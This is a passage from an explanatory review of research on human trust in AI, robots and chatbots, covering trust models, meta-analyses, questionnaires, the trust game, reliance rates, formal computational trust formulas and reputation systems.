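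Every source of trust in Hoff and Bashir's division could raise the woman's trust in the chatbot. She may be a trusting person, she wants relief quickly, the chatbot has good reviews, and its answers keep proving correct. The payment fits into the division only as news that damages the chatbot's reputation. Even then, it would count as a fall in her initial learned trust, just as it would if the news were that the chatbot makes mistakes rather than that it takes money.

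Researchers have still found sorting by source convenient for newer systems. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* uses the same three types, and *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, a review of 57 studies, uses a similar grouping of user-based, context-based and dynamic factors. In *Trust in AI chatbots*, Ng and Zhang (2025) used five groups for the 40 articles they reviewed: user, machine, interaction, social and context-related factors. They also found that the articles defined and measured trust inconsistently, so two articles in the same group may not be about the same thing.

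### Performance trust and moral trust

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who study how people interact with robots, made explicit the moral judgements that the terms "process" and "purpose" had obscured. Their 2021 model separates performance trust, the belief that an agent is reliable and capable, from moral trust, the belief that it is sincere, ethical and benevolent. Their questionnaire, based on the model, lets people answer that a quality such as sincerity does not apply to the machine.

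This model describes the paid recommendation more precisely than the others. The woman's performance trust can stay high while her moral trust falls, and the separate parts of moral trust show what kind of wrong she thinks the chatbot has done. The chatbot is insincere if it hides the payment. Labeling the recommendation as paid makes it sincere, but it still chose the brand for the maker's benefit, not hers. Mayer and colleagues would put both sincerity and ethics under integrity, which makes the label's effect harder to follow.

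Similar distinctions appear in research on children. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) analysed social trust and trust in competence separately across 20 studies. A low moral trust score would show only that the woman attributes bad faith to the chatbot, and Ryan could reply that she should attribute it to the operator.

### What moves trust

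A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies to estimate how strongly one thing affects another. The best-known one in this field is *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) found 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010, 10 with usable correlations and 11 with usable experiments.

A correlation measures how closely trust and some factor rise and fall together. By the paper's benchmarks, 0.10 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.40 large. For the experiments, the paper uses Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives the pooled effects, with the number of studies in brackets.

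| Factor | Correlation with trust | Experimental effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot, overall | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's other attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| Setting | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Performance, which includes reliability and false alarms, had the largest effect in both columns. The common claim that people trust machines that work comes from this result, but a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the differences in trust, and the experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies. Other attributes, such as a robot's personality or its resemblance to a human, had almost no correlation with trust but a sizeable effect in experiments.

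The result for human factors is weaker still. It rests on two experiments with effects of 0.01 and −0.88, which differ widely even though the average is near zero. Hancock and colleagues attribute the lack of findings partly to a lack of studies. They also note that nearly all the research measured trust only once, with a questionnaire after a single interaction. Such studies may also neglect what people have at stake. *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction* observes that researchers often define trust in terms of vulnerability and then overlook its role.

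Another gap, which matters more for the chatbot, is that Hancock and colleagues searched for studies of failure rates, proximity, workload, personality and much else, but not for studies of whose interests a robot serves. Their finding that performance matters most covers only the factors that researchers had chosen to study, so it isn't evidence that motives matter less.

*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the earlier analysis and found significant influences on trust in all three categories, including the human one. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) similarly analyzed 65 articles on AI, covering chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and algorithms with no body. Human, machine and setting factors all predicted trust. Reliability and human-likeness were among the significant influences, and some influences were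 unrelated to how well the AI performed.

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) points out that the human-related effects in that meta-analysis were small overall, and that the known factors predicted trust less well for chatbots than for the other three kinds of AI.

Kaplan and colleagues intended their results to help designers raise or lower trust as required. In a 2021 talk, *Trust in AI*, Hancock warned that the model could increase trust "even in malevolent systems". The operator of the paid chatbot could do this by giving it a human name and a warm manner while leaving the payment in place.

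Explainability is less closely tied to trust than many designers hope. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.194 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it, so explainability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. This weak link is not necessarily a problem, since a good explanation of a poor system should lower trust in it.

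Other recent meta-analyses examine acceptance, meaning people's readiness to use AI, which is related to trust but distinct from it. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found that acceptance depends on an AI's capability, its role, the breadth of its expertise and its human-likeness. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, used 40 studies to test a sequence closer to the one that the psychological models propose. They found that perceived usefulness and expected performance affected acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes, which in turn predicted people's intention to use AI. This fits the proposed order, but this kind of statistical model cannot prove that trust came before the intention.

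### From robots and alarms to language models

Much of the older evidence comes from machines whose failures are easy to notice. The operator of a fire alarm, for example, usually learns soon enough whether there was a fire. A woman who asks a language model about her hay fever has no comparable way to discover that the answer left something out. She has to judge the model's performance largely from its text, and fluent text can contain poor advice. The older finding about performance may therefore apply much more reliably to how competent an agent seems than to how competent it is.

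*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) offers some evidence that seeming competent matters. Participants decided whether to approve or reject, interacted with a conversational AI, and decided again. Their trust in the AI's competence was linked to their final decision, though the evidence is thin (p = 0.04, just inside the usual threshold). The researchers detected no such link for emotional trust. Participants who knew more about AI trusted the AI's competence less.

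The same study found that a warm style had almost no effect on emotional trust, about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. That seems to conflict with the finding stated in the title of *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. The results could both be right if friendly wording doesn't make an agent seem warm, or if coldness reduces trust but extra warmth doesn't increase it. In either case, designers can't assume that what worked for a robot's face or voice will work for a chatbot's writing.

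Some also argue that language models call for different models of trust. Because AI lacks agency, researchers have concentrated on measurable qualities such as reliability, accuracy and transparency. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* objects that language models imitate human agency in conversation well enough that people judge them as they judge one another. If so, the original trio of ability, benevolence and integrity suits a chatbot better than the version that Lee and See adapted for machines, and Malle and Ullman's moral dimensions are hard to leave out. The weak predictions for chatbots in Kaplan and colleagues' analysis are consistent with this, but they could equally reflect a shortage of good studies.

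*Why we believe chatbots* defines trust in a chatbot as a willingness to accept and act on its outputs without checking them independently. Trust is calibrated when it matches how accurate and verifiable those outputs are. This definition suits the study of false answers, which are a serious problem in medicine. But if a woman buys a spray because a chatbot recommended it, her trust is perfectly calibrated by this standard as long as the answer was accurate and she could have verified every sentence. Her trust could count as misplaced only if the definition also took into account who chose which facts to tell her, and for whose benefit.

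## Measuring trust and checking whether it is deserved

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they ask people about it, watch whether people follow an agent's advice, or give them money to risk on the agent. These methods often give different results for the same person, and none of them shows on its own whether the agent deserved the trust.

### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire consists of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate how well each statement describes a system, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 7 counts as a 1, and then average all 12.

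*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this average responds to how well an AI works. In the study, 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app. The phone assistant's average trust score was 5.03 when it had previously found a good plan and 3.38 when it had recommended one with poor reception and too little data. People with higher trust scores also tended to have stronger intentions to use the systems, and statistical models that included these scores accounted for over 70% of the differences in intention. But participants only imagined using the systems and stated their intentions moments later in the same survey, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would rely on such systems in practice.

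A single average can also hide differences in how people judge a system. A user who learns that a medical chatbot takes money for its recommendations could rate it high for reliability and low for integrity, and get the same average as someone who finds it mediocre at everything. The statement "I am familiar with the system" counts as favourable, but people can be very familiar with a system because it keeps failing.

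Averaging also treats distrust as the opposite of trust. Opwis, Wintersberger and Brühlmann tested this in an online experiment with 1,485 people and found that the answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. Someone who answers 6 to all 12 statements is both confident and wary, which is a reasonable attitude to a capable agent that sometimes oversteps. Once the distrust answers are reversed, their average is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone with no strong opinion who answers 4 throughout.

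*Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the available measures, points out that participants find it hard to estimate their trust precisely. Asking them about it may also change what they do next, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that a trust questionnaire changes how much people then depend on an AI.

### Two scales that barely agree

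McGrath and colleagues cite a review that counted 30 scales for trust in technology. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compares two of the standard ones, Jian's scale and one that Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 to fit Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose.

Confirmatory factor analysis checks whether people's answers to different questions rise and fall together, as they should if the questions reflect the same underlying attitude. Yamani and colleagues applied it to answers from 129 students in four earlier experiments. The students had worked in a simple flight simulator with an imperfect automatic alarm and had filled in both questionnaires.

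Each scale had the internal structure its users expect, but the two were only weakly related. Jian's trust statements predicted all three of Chancey's bases of trust, with small to medium effects, while the distrust statements predicted none.

The choice of questionnaire can change what a study finds. In one of the four experiments, some students did two tasks at once and others did three. The students with three tasks trusted the alarm more according to Jian's scale, but Chancey's scale showed no difference. In another experiment, only Chancey's scale showed that a heavier workload affected trust.

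Two studies that disagree about what raises trust may therefore differ only in their questionnaires. Meta-analyses have the same problem, because a pooled correlation between trust and, say, reliability can combine answers to quite different questions. Defining trust as Lee and See do and then measuring it with Jian's average is also a mistake, because that average includes distrust statements, which appear to measure something else.

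Some pairs of scales agree more closely. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* presents a 2026 questionnaire whose trust statements correlate at 0.67 with Jian's scale, though this means the two share only about 45% of their variation. Yamani's result comes from students and simple alarms, so it may not hold for chatbots. Until someone has compared two particular scales, it is safest to compare groups that answered the same one.

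### Watching what people do

Reliance is easier to observe than trust. A researcher can count how often people accept an agent's advice, how often they override it or how long they leave it running unsupervised. But these counts can't replace a questionnaire, because people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average.

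People may accept an agent's advice only because they already held the same view. If a caseworker believes that a client's rent is $1,000 and the agent enters $1,000, her approval shows only that the agent's figure matches hers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* warns that simply counting acceptances cannot separate this kind of agreement from real reliance.

A common solution is to ask for the person's own answer before showing them the AI's. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. If a caseworker and an agent disagree about ten fields and the caseworker switches in six, the rate is 60%. However, this also makes people think about the problem first. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites evidence that answering first reduces overreliance, so a study that uses this step may underestimate how much people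 rely on an agent in ordinary work.

### The trust game

Economists measure trust by what people will risk. The standard method is a game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Two anonymous players each receive $10. The first player sends the second any amount x, from nothing to the full $10, and the experimenter triples it. The second player then returns any amount y of the tripled money. They finish with:

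First player: 10 − x + y

Second player: 10 + 3x − y

EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the experiment for students, reports that 30 of the 32 first players sent money and that the average amount sent was $5.16. On average, they got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. A second player who cares only about money would return nothing, so a first player who expected this should have sent nothing.

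The amount sent in the trust game reflects a good deal of generosity as well as trust. In *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) had 359 students play the game with 100 units of money and also play a version in which the recipient could return nothing. The students sent 45 units on average in the trust game and 24 in the other version. Of those who sent money in the trust game, 38% expected to get back less than they had sent. Expectations of return still accounted for most of the differences in how much people sent, so the game does measure trust.

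In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) adapted the game for a chatbot. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. Each person then received 100 points, worth real money, and could send some to the chatbot. Someone who sent 60 kept 40, and the chatbot received 180. The person finished with 130 if the chatbot returned 90, but with only 40 if it returned nothing.

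The researchers varied how human the chatbot seemed. The most human version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response times and behaved warmly. On a five-point scale, people rated it 0.39 higher for humanlikeness than the most machine-like version. They also wrote it more messages, but they did not send it more points (d = 0.002). Self-reported trust did not rise overall either, although the results differed between countries.

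This is good evidence that a human manner does not necessarily increase trust, at least after a short chat about food. It is less clear what the points measured. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, and a chatbot that did so would return nothing. People who sent points may have doubted this description or enjoyed the gamble. The game also concerns whether a chatbot will share, and someone who expects it to keep every point may still believe its advice about hay fever.

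### When the agent is right and when it is wrong

Researchers can tell whether trust is deserved only if they know how good the agent is. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, argues that people's willingness to use an AI, accept it or delegate to it does not by itself show that their trust is calibrated. For *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (2023), Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller searched more than 1,000 papers for studies that compared people's trust with what a system could do, and kept 96. They left out studies that only tested whether an explanation increased trust, because an increase may be good or bad depending on the system. All 96 took place online or in a laboratory.

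The simplest test sorts decisions into four cells. In a hypothetical example, a form-filling agent suggests entries for 100 fields and gets 80 right. Two caseworkers, Maya and Tom, each decide which suggestions to accept.

| Agent's suggestion | Caseworker's decision | Result | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Appropriate reliance | 80 | 60 |
| Right | Rejects | Underreliance | 0 | 20 |
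| Wrong | Accepts | Overreliance | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Appropriate rejection | 20 | 0 |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject. Maya's rates are both zero. Tom's overreliance rate is 20/20, or 100%, and his underreliance rate is 20/80, or 25%.

Yet Maya and Tom both accept 80 suggestions. Suppose they also rate their trust in each suggestion, giving 100 to those they accept and 0 to those they reject. Both average 80, which matches the agent's 80% accuracy. A researcher who compared average trust with average accuracy would conclude that both are perfectly calibrated, although Tom accepts all of the agent's errors. He could easily do so if the errors look tidy, like the shortened phone number in Propel's test.

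Both rates are necessary because a caseworker who accepts everything has an underreliance rate of zero, and one who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero. The overreliance rate becomes unstable when an agent rarely makes errors. If the agent makes one error in 100 fields, a caseworker's rate can only be 0% or 100%, so researchers need many more cases or have to plant errors.

The table classifies decisions by how they turned out, which can be unfair. Irlenbusch defines overreliance more narrowly, as following an AI despite evidence that something is wrong with it. Accepting a wrong suggestion may be sensible if it looks exactly like the right ones and the agent has an excellent record. Rejecting good advice can be sensible too, for example when someone objects on principle to a machine making the decision.

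The result also depends on whether "right" means accurate or in the person's interests, since the paid recommendation of a nasal spray was accurate but not in the person's interests. Even good scores do not prove that trust is warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Researchers can test that by making the agent worse for some people without telling them and checking whether those people accept its suggestions less often.

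### Explanations, stated limits and visible corrections

Designers often add explanations hoping to improve calibration. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* reviews research suggesting that explanations can raise trust without reliably improving decisions. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which more information about how a system worked made people worse at spotting and correcting its mistakes, possibly because there was too much to take in.

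The two rates show why a rise in trust can be misleading. Suppose a caseworker accepts 60 of an agent's 80 right suggestions and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. After the agent starts explaining its suggestions, she accepts 72 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Her underreliance falls from 25% to 10%, but her overreliance rises from 50% to 75%. Whether the explanations helped depends on whether the time she saves outweighs the harm from accepting more wrong suggestions.

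*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested the effect of telling people about an agent's limits. In the study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's predictions about 15 pictures of skin lesions. Every prediction came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability and a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced it. Because everyone saw all three aids, the study did not test the effect of explanations.

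Participants first received one of five introductions. One had no example predictions, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth also warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same. People who read this warning rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples. The difference in calibration was inconsistent, and for trust ratings it appeared with only three of the six measures of the AI's performance. The warning had no clear effect on answers to a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for differences such as people's propensity to trust.

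The pictures people saw seemed to matter far more than the introductions. The researchers had divided the pictures into five sets, on which the AI performed differently. Differences between the sets accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust ratings were calibrated, while the introductions added about 3%. But the 31% partly reflects how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, they would look perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and badly calibrated on one where it was 50% accurate. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

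Calibration did not improve over the 15 pictures, but participants never learned which predictions were correct. With feedback, people can learn to reinterpret an AI's confidence. The study also recorded only ratings, so it cannot show whether a warning would have stopped anyone from following bad advice.

Visible corrections raise a different problem because they also reveal that somebody made a mistake. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students who were planning their courses with a human adviser. For some participants, the adviser at first missed that they had chosen an invalid course. The adviser then found the error alone, found it by asking an AI to check, or was alerted to it automatically by an AI. Everyone ended up with a correct timetable.

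People who saw an error trusted the adviser less, rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence lower, and were less willing to use the adviser again. The AI that had caught the error gained no trust. Neither an AI's involvement nor who started the check made a significant difference, although the study was too small to rule out modest effects.

The lower opinion of the adviser's expertise is fair, since the adviser missed something, but the lower ratings for integrity and benevolence are harder to justify. One correct catch is weak evidence that the AI is reliable, so people were not clearly wrong to leave their opinion of it unchanged. In an office where clients watch an agent correct a caseworker's entries, the forms may become more accurate while clients come to trust the caseworker less, which would give staff a reason to hide the corrections.

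### The evacuation robot

The best-known example of overtrust in a robot comes from a staged emergency in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it guided badly. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit instead of the marked door people had come in through. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it guide badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

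The dark room is the clearer case of overreliance, because the robot's advice there was plainly bad. The main result is harder to interpret because everyone followed the robot, so the experiment could not detect whether its earlier mistakes had reduced anyone's trust. People may also have followed it because the smoke left them little time to think, or because they assumed somebody responsible for the building had put it there.

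In the later *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had people find their way through a virtual maze with or without a robot's help. People whose robot guided them badly reported much less trust in it, and these reports closely matched whether they chose to use it again. The participants in the smoke may have behaved differently because they were under pressure, but they also faced a physical robot in a real building, so the comparison does not establish that pressure was the cause.

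### Accepting answers unchecked

Counting how often people accept an agent's output does not show whether they checked it. If an agent gets 99 of 100 fields on a form right, a caseworker who approves the form without reading it accepts all 100 fields, and a careful colleague accepts only the 99 correct ones. Their acceptance counts are almost identical, but only the colleague would notice if the agent got worse.

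Evidence about how people check the output of language models still comes largely from self-reports. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while people with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically. This fits the idea that trust replaces checking. But the survey did not establish whether the confidence or the change in critical thinking came first, and some of the unchecked work may have been too trivial or too reliable to need checking.

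Low trust does not guarantee careful checking either. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* relied on AI answers that they rated poorly. They trusted instructors and teaching assistants for their experience but turned to them less, because of social barriers to asking. The interviews cannot show how often the students checked an answer before using it, but making it easier to ask a person might reduce their reliance on answers they doubt.

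## Trust calculated by software agents

A software agent that buys goods from other programs, assigns them tasks or asks them for data has to decide which ones to depend on. It needs a rule for this choice, which a person could make on a hunch. Computer scientists have been writing such rules since the early 1990s, some only for software and others also to try to explain human trust.

### Marsh's formula

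Much of this work goes back to Marsh's (1994) doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, which separates three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's general readiness to trust, built from all its past experience. General trust is how far it trusts a particular partner, and situational trust is how far it trusts that partner with a particular job. Each is a number from −1 (complete distrust) up to, but not including, 1. Marsh excludes 1 because he holds that blind trust involves no consideration of the partner and so is not trust, though Nguyen's experienced climber would be a counterexample.

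The agent calculates situational trust by multiplying three numbers:

situational trust = U × I × T

U is what the agent expects to gain from the job, I is how important the job is to it, and T is its general trust in the partner, estimated from similar situations in the past. The agent cooperates if the result is higher than a threshold:

cooperation threshold = I × risk ÷ (competence + T)

In Marsh's example, two agents each have a piece of furniture that takes two to lift. One of them puts its gain at 0.8, the importance at 0.5 and its general trust in the other at 0.63, so its situational trust is 0.252. With a risk of 0.4 and a competence of 0.7, the threshold is 0.150. The agent's trust is above the threshold, so it accepts help. Marsh then lowers general trust to 0.25 and raises the importance to 0.85, with a risk of 0.3 and a competence of 0.8. Situational trust is now 0.170, below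 the threshold of 0.243, so the agent refuses. If both agents have orders to move the furniture, Marsh suggests a safety net, such as moving each piece a little at a time so that neither agent can get its own furniture moved and then leave.

Importance multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the agent that refused at an importance of 0.85 would also have refused at 0.1. Importance affects the decision only when the other agent is a complete stranger, because Marsh estimates a stranger's competence partly from the importance of the job.

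Marsh acknowledges other oddities. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an agent that distrusts its partner and expects a loss from the job ends up with positive situational trust. The threshold also fails when distrust outweighs competence. Suppose the gain is 0.8, the importance and the risk are both 0.5, the partner's competence is 0.2 and general trust is −0.7. Situational trust is −0.28, which is above the threshold of −0.5, so the agent cooperates with an incompetent partner it distrusts. Marsh suggests that later versions might take trust back out of the threshold.

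The thesis tests these rules only on simple simulated agents. Chandrasekharan (2002) doubts that the rules would describe people well, and gives the example of a taxi driver who has always driven a passenger safely but has just walked out of a bar. The driver meets all the formula's criteria, yet the passenger would probably not get in. Marsh could answer that the passenger should raise the estimate of risk, but an agent using the formula would already have to know that coming out of a bar is relevant. The formula also leaves no room for the driver to explain that he only went in to look for a friend.

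### Trust as a set of beliefs

A single number also leaves out the reasons for expecting success. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that trust is a structure of beliefs and goals. Falcone and Firozabadi (1999), in *The challenge of trust*, a report on a 1998 workshop, list the parts of this structure. The trusting agent has a goal and believes that its partner can do the task, that the partner will do it, and that relying on the partner is necessary or at least better than not relying on it. If the partner has intentions of its own, the agent must also believe that the partner intends to do the task, will not give up, and knows that it is able to do it. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, also include opportunity, since a willing and able partner still fails if circumstances prevent it from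 acting.

These beliefs lead the agent to delegate the task. It stops looking for alternatives, does not do the task itself and pursues its goal through the partner. The decision to delegate is yes or no, although each belief can be more or less certain.

A probability of success alone does not show why an agent might fail. In an invented example, a county can send a difficult benefits case to either of two form-filling services. Service A has a 90% chance of being able to handle the case but only a 60% chance of making the effort, because it favours work that pays better. Service B has a 60% chance of being able and a 90% chance of making the effort. If ability and effort are independent, each service has a 54% chance of success. A fee high enough to guarantee effort would raise A's chance to 90% and B's to 60%, while a case simple enough for anyone to handle would raise A's to 60% and B's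 to 90%. If the county knew only the 54% figure, it could not tell whether to offer more money or an easier case.

The model has gaps too. Chandrasekharan points out that it doesn't explain how an agent forms its beliefs about a partner's mind, and that people often trust an old friend in general, without a particular goal in mind. At the workshop, other participants objected that people who delegate do not trust the other party and want a contract to protect them. Castelfranchi and Falcone replied that this is still trust, but it involves a third party, an authority that can control and punish.

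Demolombe, another speaker at the workshop, divided trust in a source of information similarly. A sincere source believes what it says, and a credible source's beliefs are true. A co-operative source shares what it believes, and a vigilant one believes whatever is true. The chatbot that recommended a paid brand of nasal spray could be sincere and credible, since every sentence was accurate. But it was not co-operative if its data included the cheaper spray. This is one of the few formal models that count an omission against a source that has not lied.

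### Ignorance and conflicting evidence

In Marsh's system, a trust value of 0 may mean that the agent has never met its partner, or that good and bad experiences have balanced out. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, keeps these apart. As *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) explains, it represents trust as an opinion made up of four numbers. Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) always add up to 1. The base rate (a) is the probability that the agent would assume with no evidence at all. When the agent needs a single figure, it uses what *PaTAS* (2025) calls the projected probability:

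P = b + a × u

An agent can form an opinion by counting successes (r) and failures (s). Belief is then r ÷ (r + s + W), disbelief is s ÷ (r + s + W) and uncertainty is W ÷ (r + s + W). *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes W as a weight that controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. The table uses the common value W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5.

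| Partner's record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 49 successes, 49 failures | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Newcomer after 8 successes | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Mixed record after 8 more successes | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The newcomer and the partner with a mixed record both start with a trust score of 0.50, but eight successes raise the newcomer's score to 0.90 and barely change the other's. A small trial is therefore useful for a newcomer but would reveal little about the partner with the mixed record. For that partner, it is more useful to find out what the failures have in common. If it always gets addresses right and phone numbers wrong, forming a separate opinion for each type of information would remove the conflict.

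Subjective logic also has a rule for second-hand reports. The listener multiplies the reporter's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the reporter, and assigns the rest to uncertainty. Suppose a reporter's opinion of a service is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and the listener's belief in the reporter is 0.5. The listener's opinion is then 0.4 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.55 uncertainty, and its projected probability is 0.675 instead of the reporter's 0.85. Under this rule, a listener ignores praise from a known liar rather than treating it as evidence that the service is bad.

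### Reputation and attacks on it

Reputation pools the experience of many parties, which helps an agent that has none of its own. In the Beta Reputation System, which Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, everyone reports their good and bad dealings. The score is (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2), where r is the total number of good dealings and s the total number of bad ones. This equals the projected probability in the table. If one group of customers reports eight good dealings and another reports two good and six bad, the pooled score is 11 ÷ 18, or 0.61.

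Anyone who can add reports can also distort the score. A service with 4 good reports and 16 bad ones scores 0.23. If its owner creates 40 false customers who each report one good dealing, the score rises to 0.73. It would be easier to close the service and reopen it under another name, since a newcomer scores 0.50. Rivals can also use false customers to lower a score. A cheat can complete 98 small jobs honestly and then steal from one large customer, which lowers the score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

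Every defence has a drawback. Discounting reports from unknown customers weakens false praise, but it also discounts reports from honest newcomers. If new services start with a low score, they have less reason to change their name to escape a bad record, but good new services struggle to find work. Weighting each report by the value of the job would expose a service that earns trust on small jobs in order to cheat on a large one, provided that customers reveal what they paid.

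Developers now face these problems with agents built on language models. *MiniRep* (2026) applies reputation to debates among such agents, and *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) applies it to agents that trade in a marketplace. The second title refers to a basic difficulty with reputation systems. They need somebody to record whether each dealing went well, but the buyer of a product such as a nasal spray may never find out.

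Language models are fairly good at judging partners from a record in which the right answers are marked. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether a model could identify the most reliable of four others from their past interactions. On one set of questions, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, leading models stayed above 85%, while two small ones scored between 40% and 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

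Even an agent that judges its partners correctly needs a way to act on that judgment. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapted the Beta system to track trust among language-model agents that negotiated repeatedly in groups that could include a hidden adversary. Agents with accurate trust estimates but no guidance on how to use them did not do significantly better than agents that ignored trust. Marsh's threshold, despite its faults, gives agents a way to turn a trust estimate into a decision.

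Alternatively, the theory can be written into a language model's instructions. Debnath et al. (2025) did this in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, using a definition close to Castelfranchi and Falcone's, in which trust depends on willingness and competence. The model's answers can cover a partner's motives, but unlike the results of a formula, they may differ even when the evidence is the same.

### When the agent also judges the person

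People who work with an agent can be unreliable too. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, describe a car in which a person drives on the agent's instructions and the agent takes over in danger. To know when to take over, the agent has to judge how far it can trust the driver. The paper defines the trust of any party x in another party y as a belief:

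T(x, y) = Bₓ(TWᵧ(x))

TWᵧ(x) is y's trustworthiness towards x, and Bₓ means "x believes". Trustworthiness has a direction because the same driver may follow one agent's instructions and ignore another's. The agent therefore needs a belief about how trustworthy the driver thinks it is. The paper's term for calibrated trust is "appropriate" trust, and mutual trust is appropriate when it is calibrated in both directions.

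The agent's trust in the driver is a weighted sum of its beliefs about the driver's ability, benevolence and integrity. It estimates integrity by comparing the driver's priorities with its own or, if it knows nothing about the driver, by averaging what other agents report. In a weighted sum, a high score for one quality can make up for a low score for another. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a driver who scores 1 for ability, 0.9 for benevolence and 0 for integrity gets a trust score of 0.78. Mayer and colleagues, however, held that a serious lack of any one quality can undermine trust.

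The account also treats a person's trust in the agent as a sign of benevolence towards it, so the agent rates that person as more trustworthy. This is reasonable when the driver's job is to follow good instructions. It would be a mistake in a benefits office, where the caseworker is there to catch the agent's errors but would get a higher rating for approving everything.

In one pair of formulas, the agent infers overtrust or undertrust from whether it believes itself more or less trustworthy than the person. This seems to be the wrong comparison, because a good driver can have a poor agent and each can still judge the other perfectly. The accompanying text gives a more sensible one, between the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness and its belief about how much the person trusts it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had not yet tested the account or specified how an agent should form these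 beliefs.

### A trust model in a working chatbot

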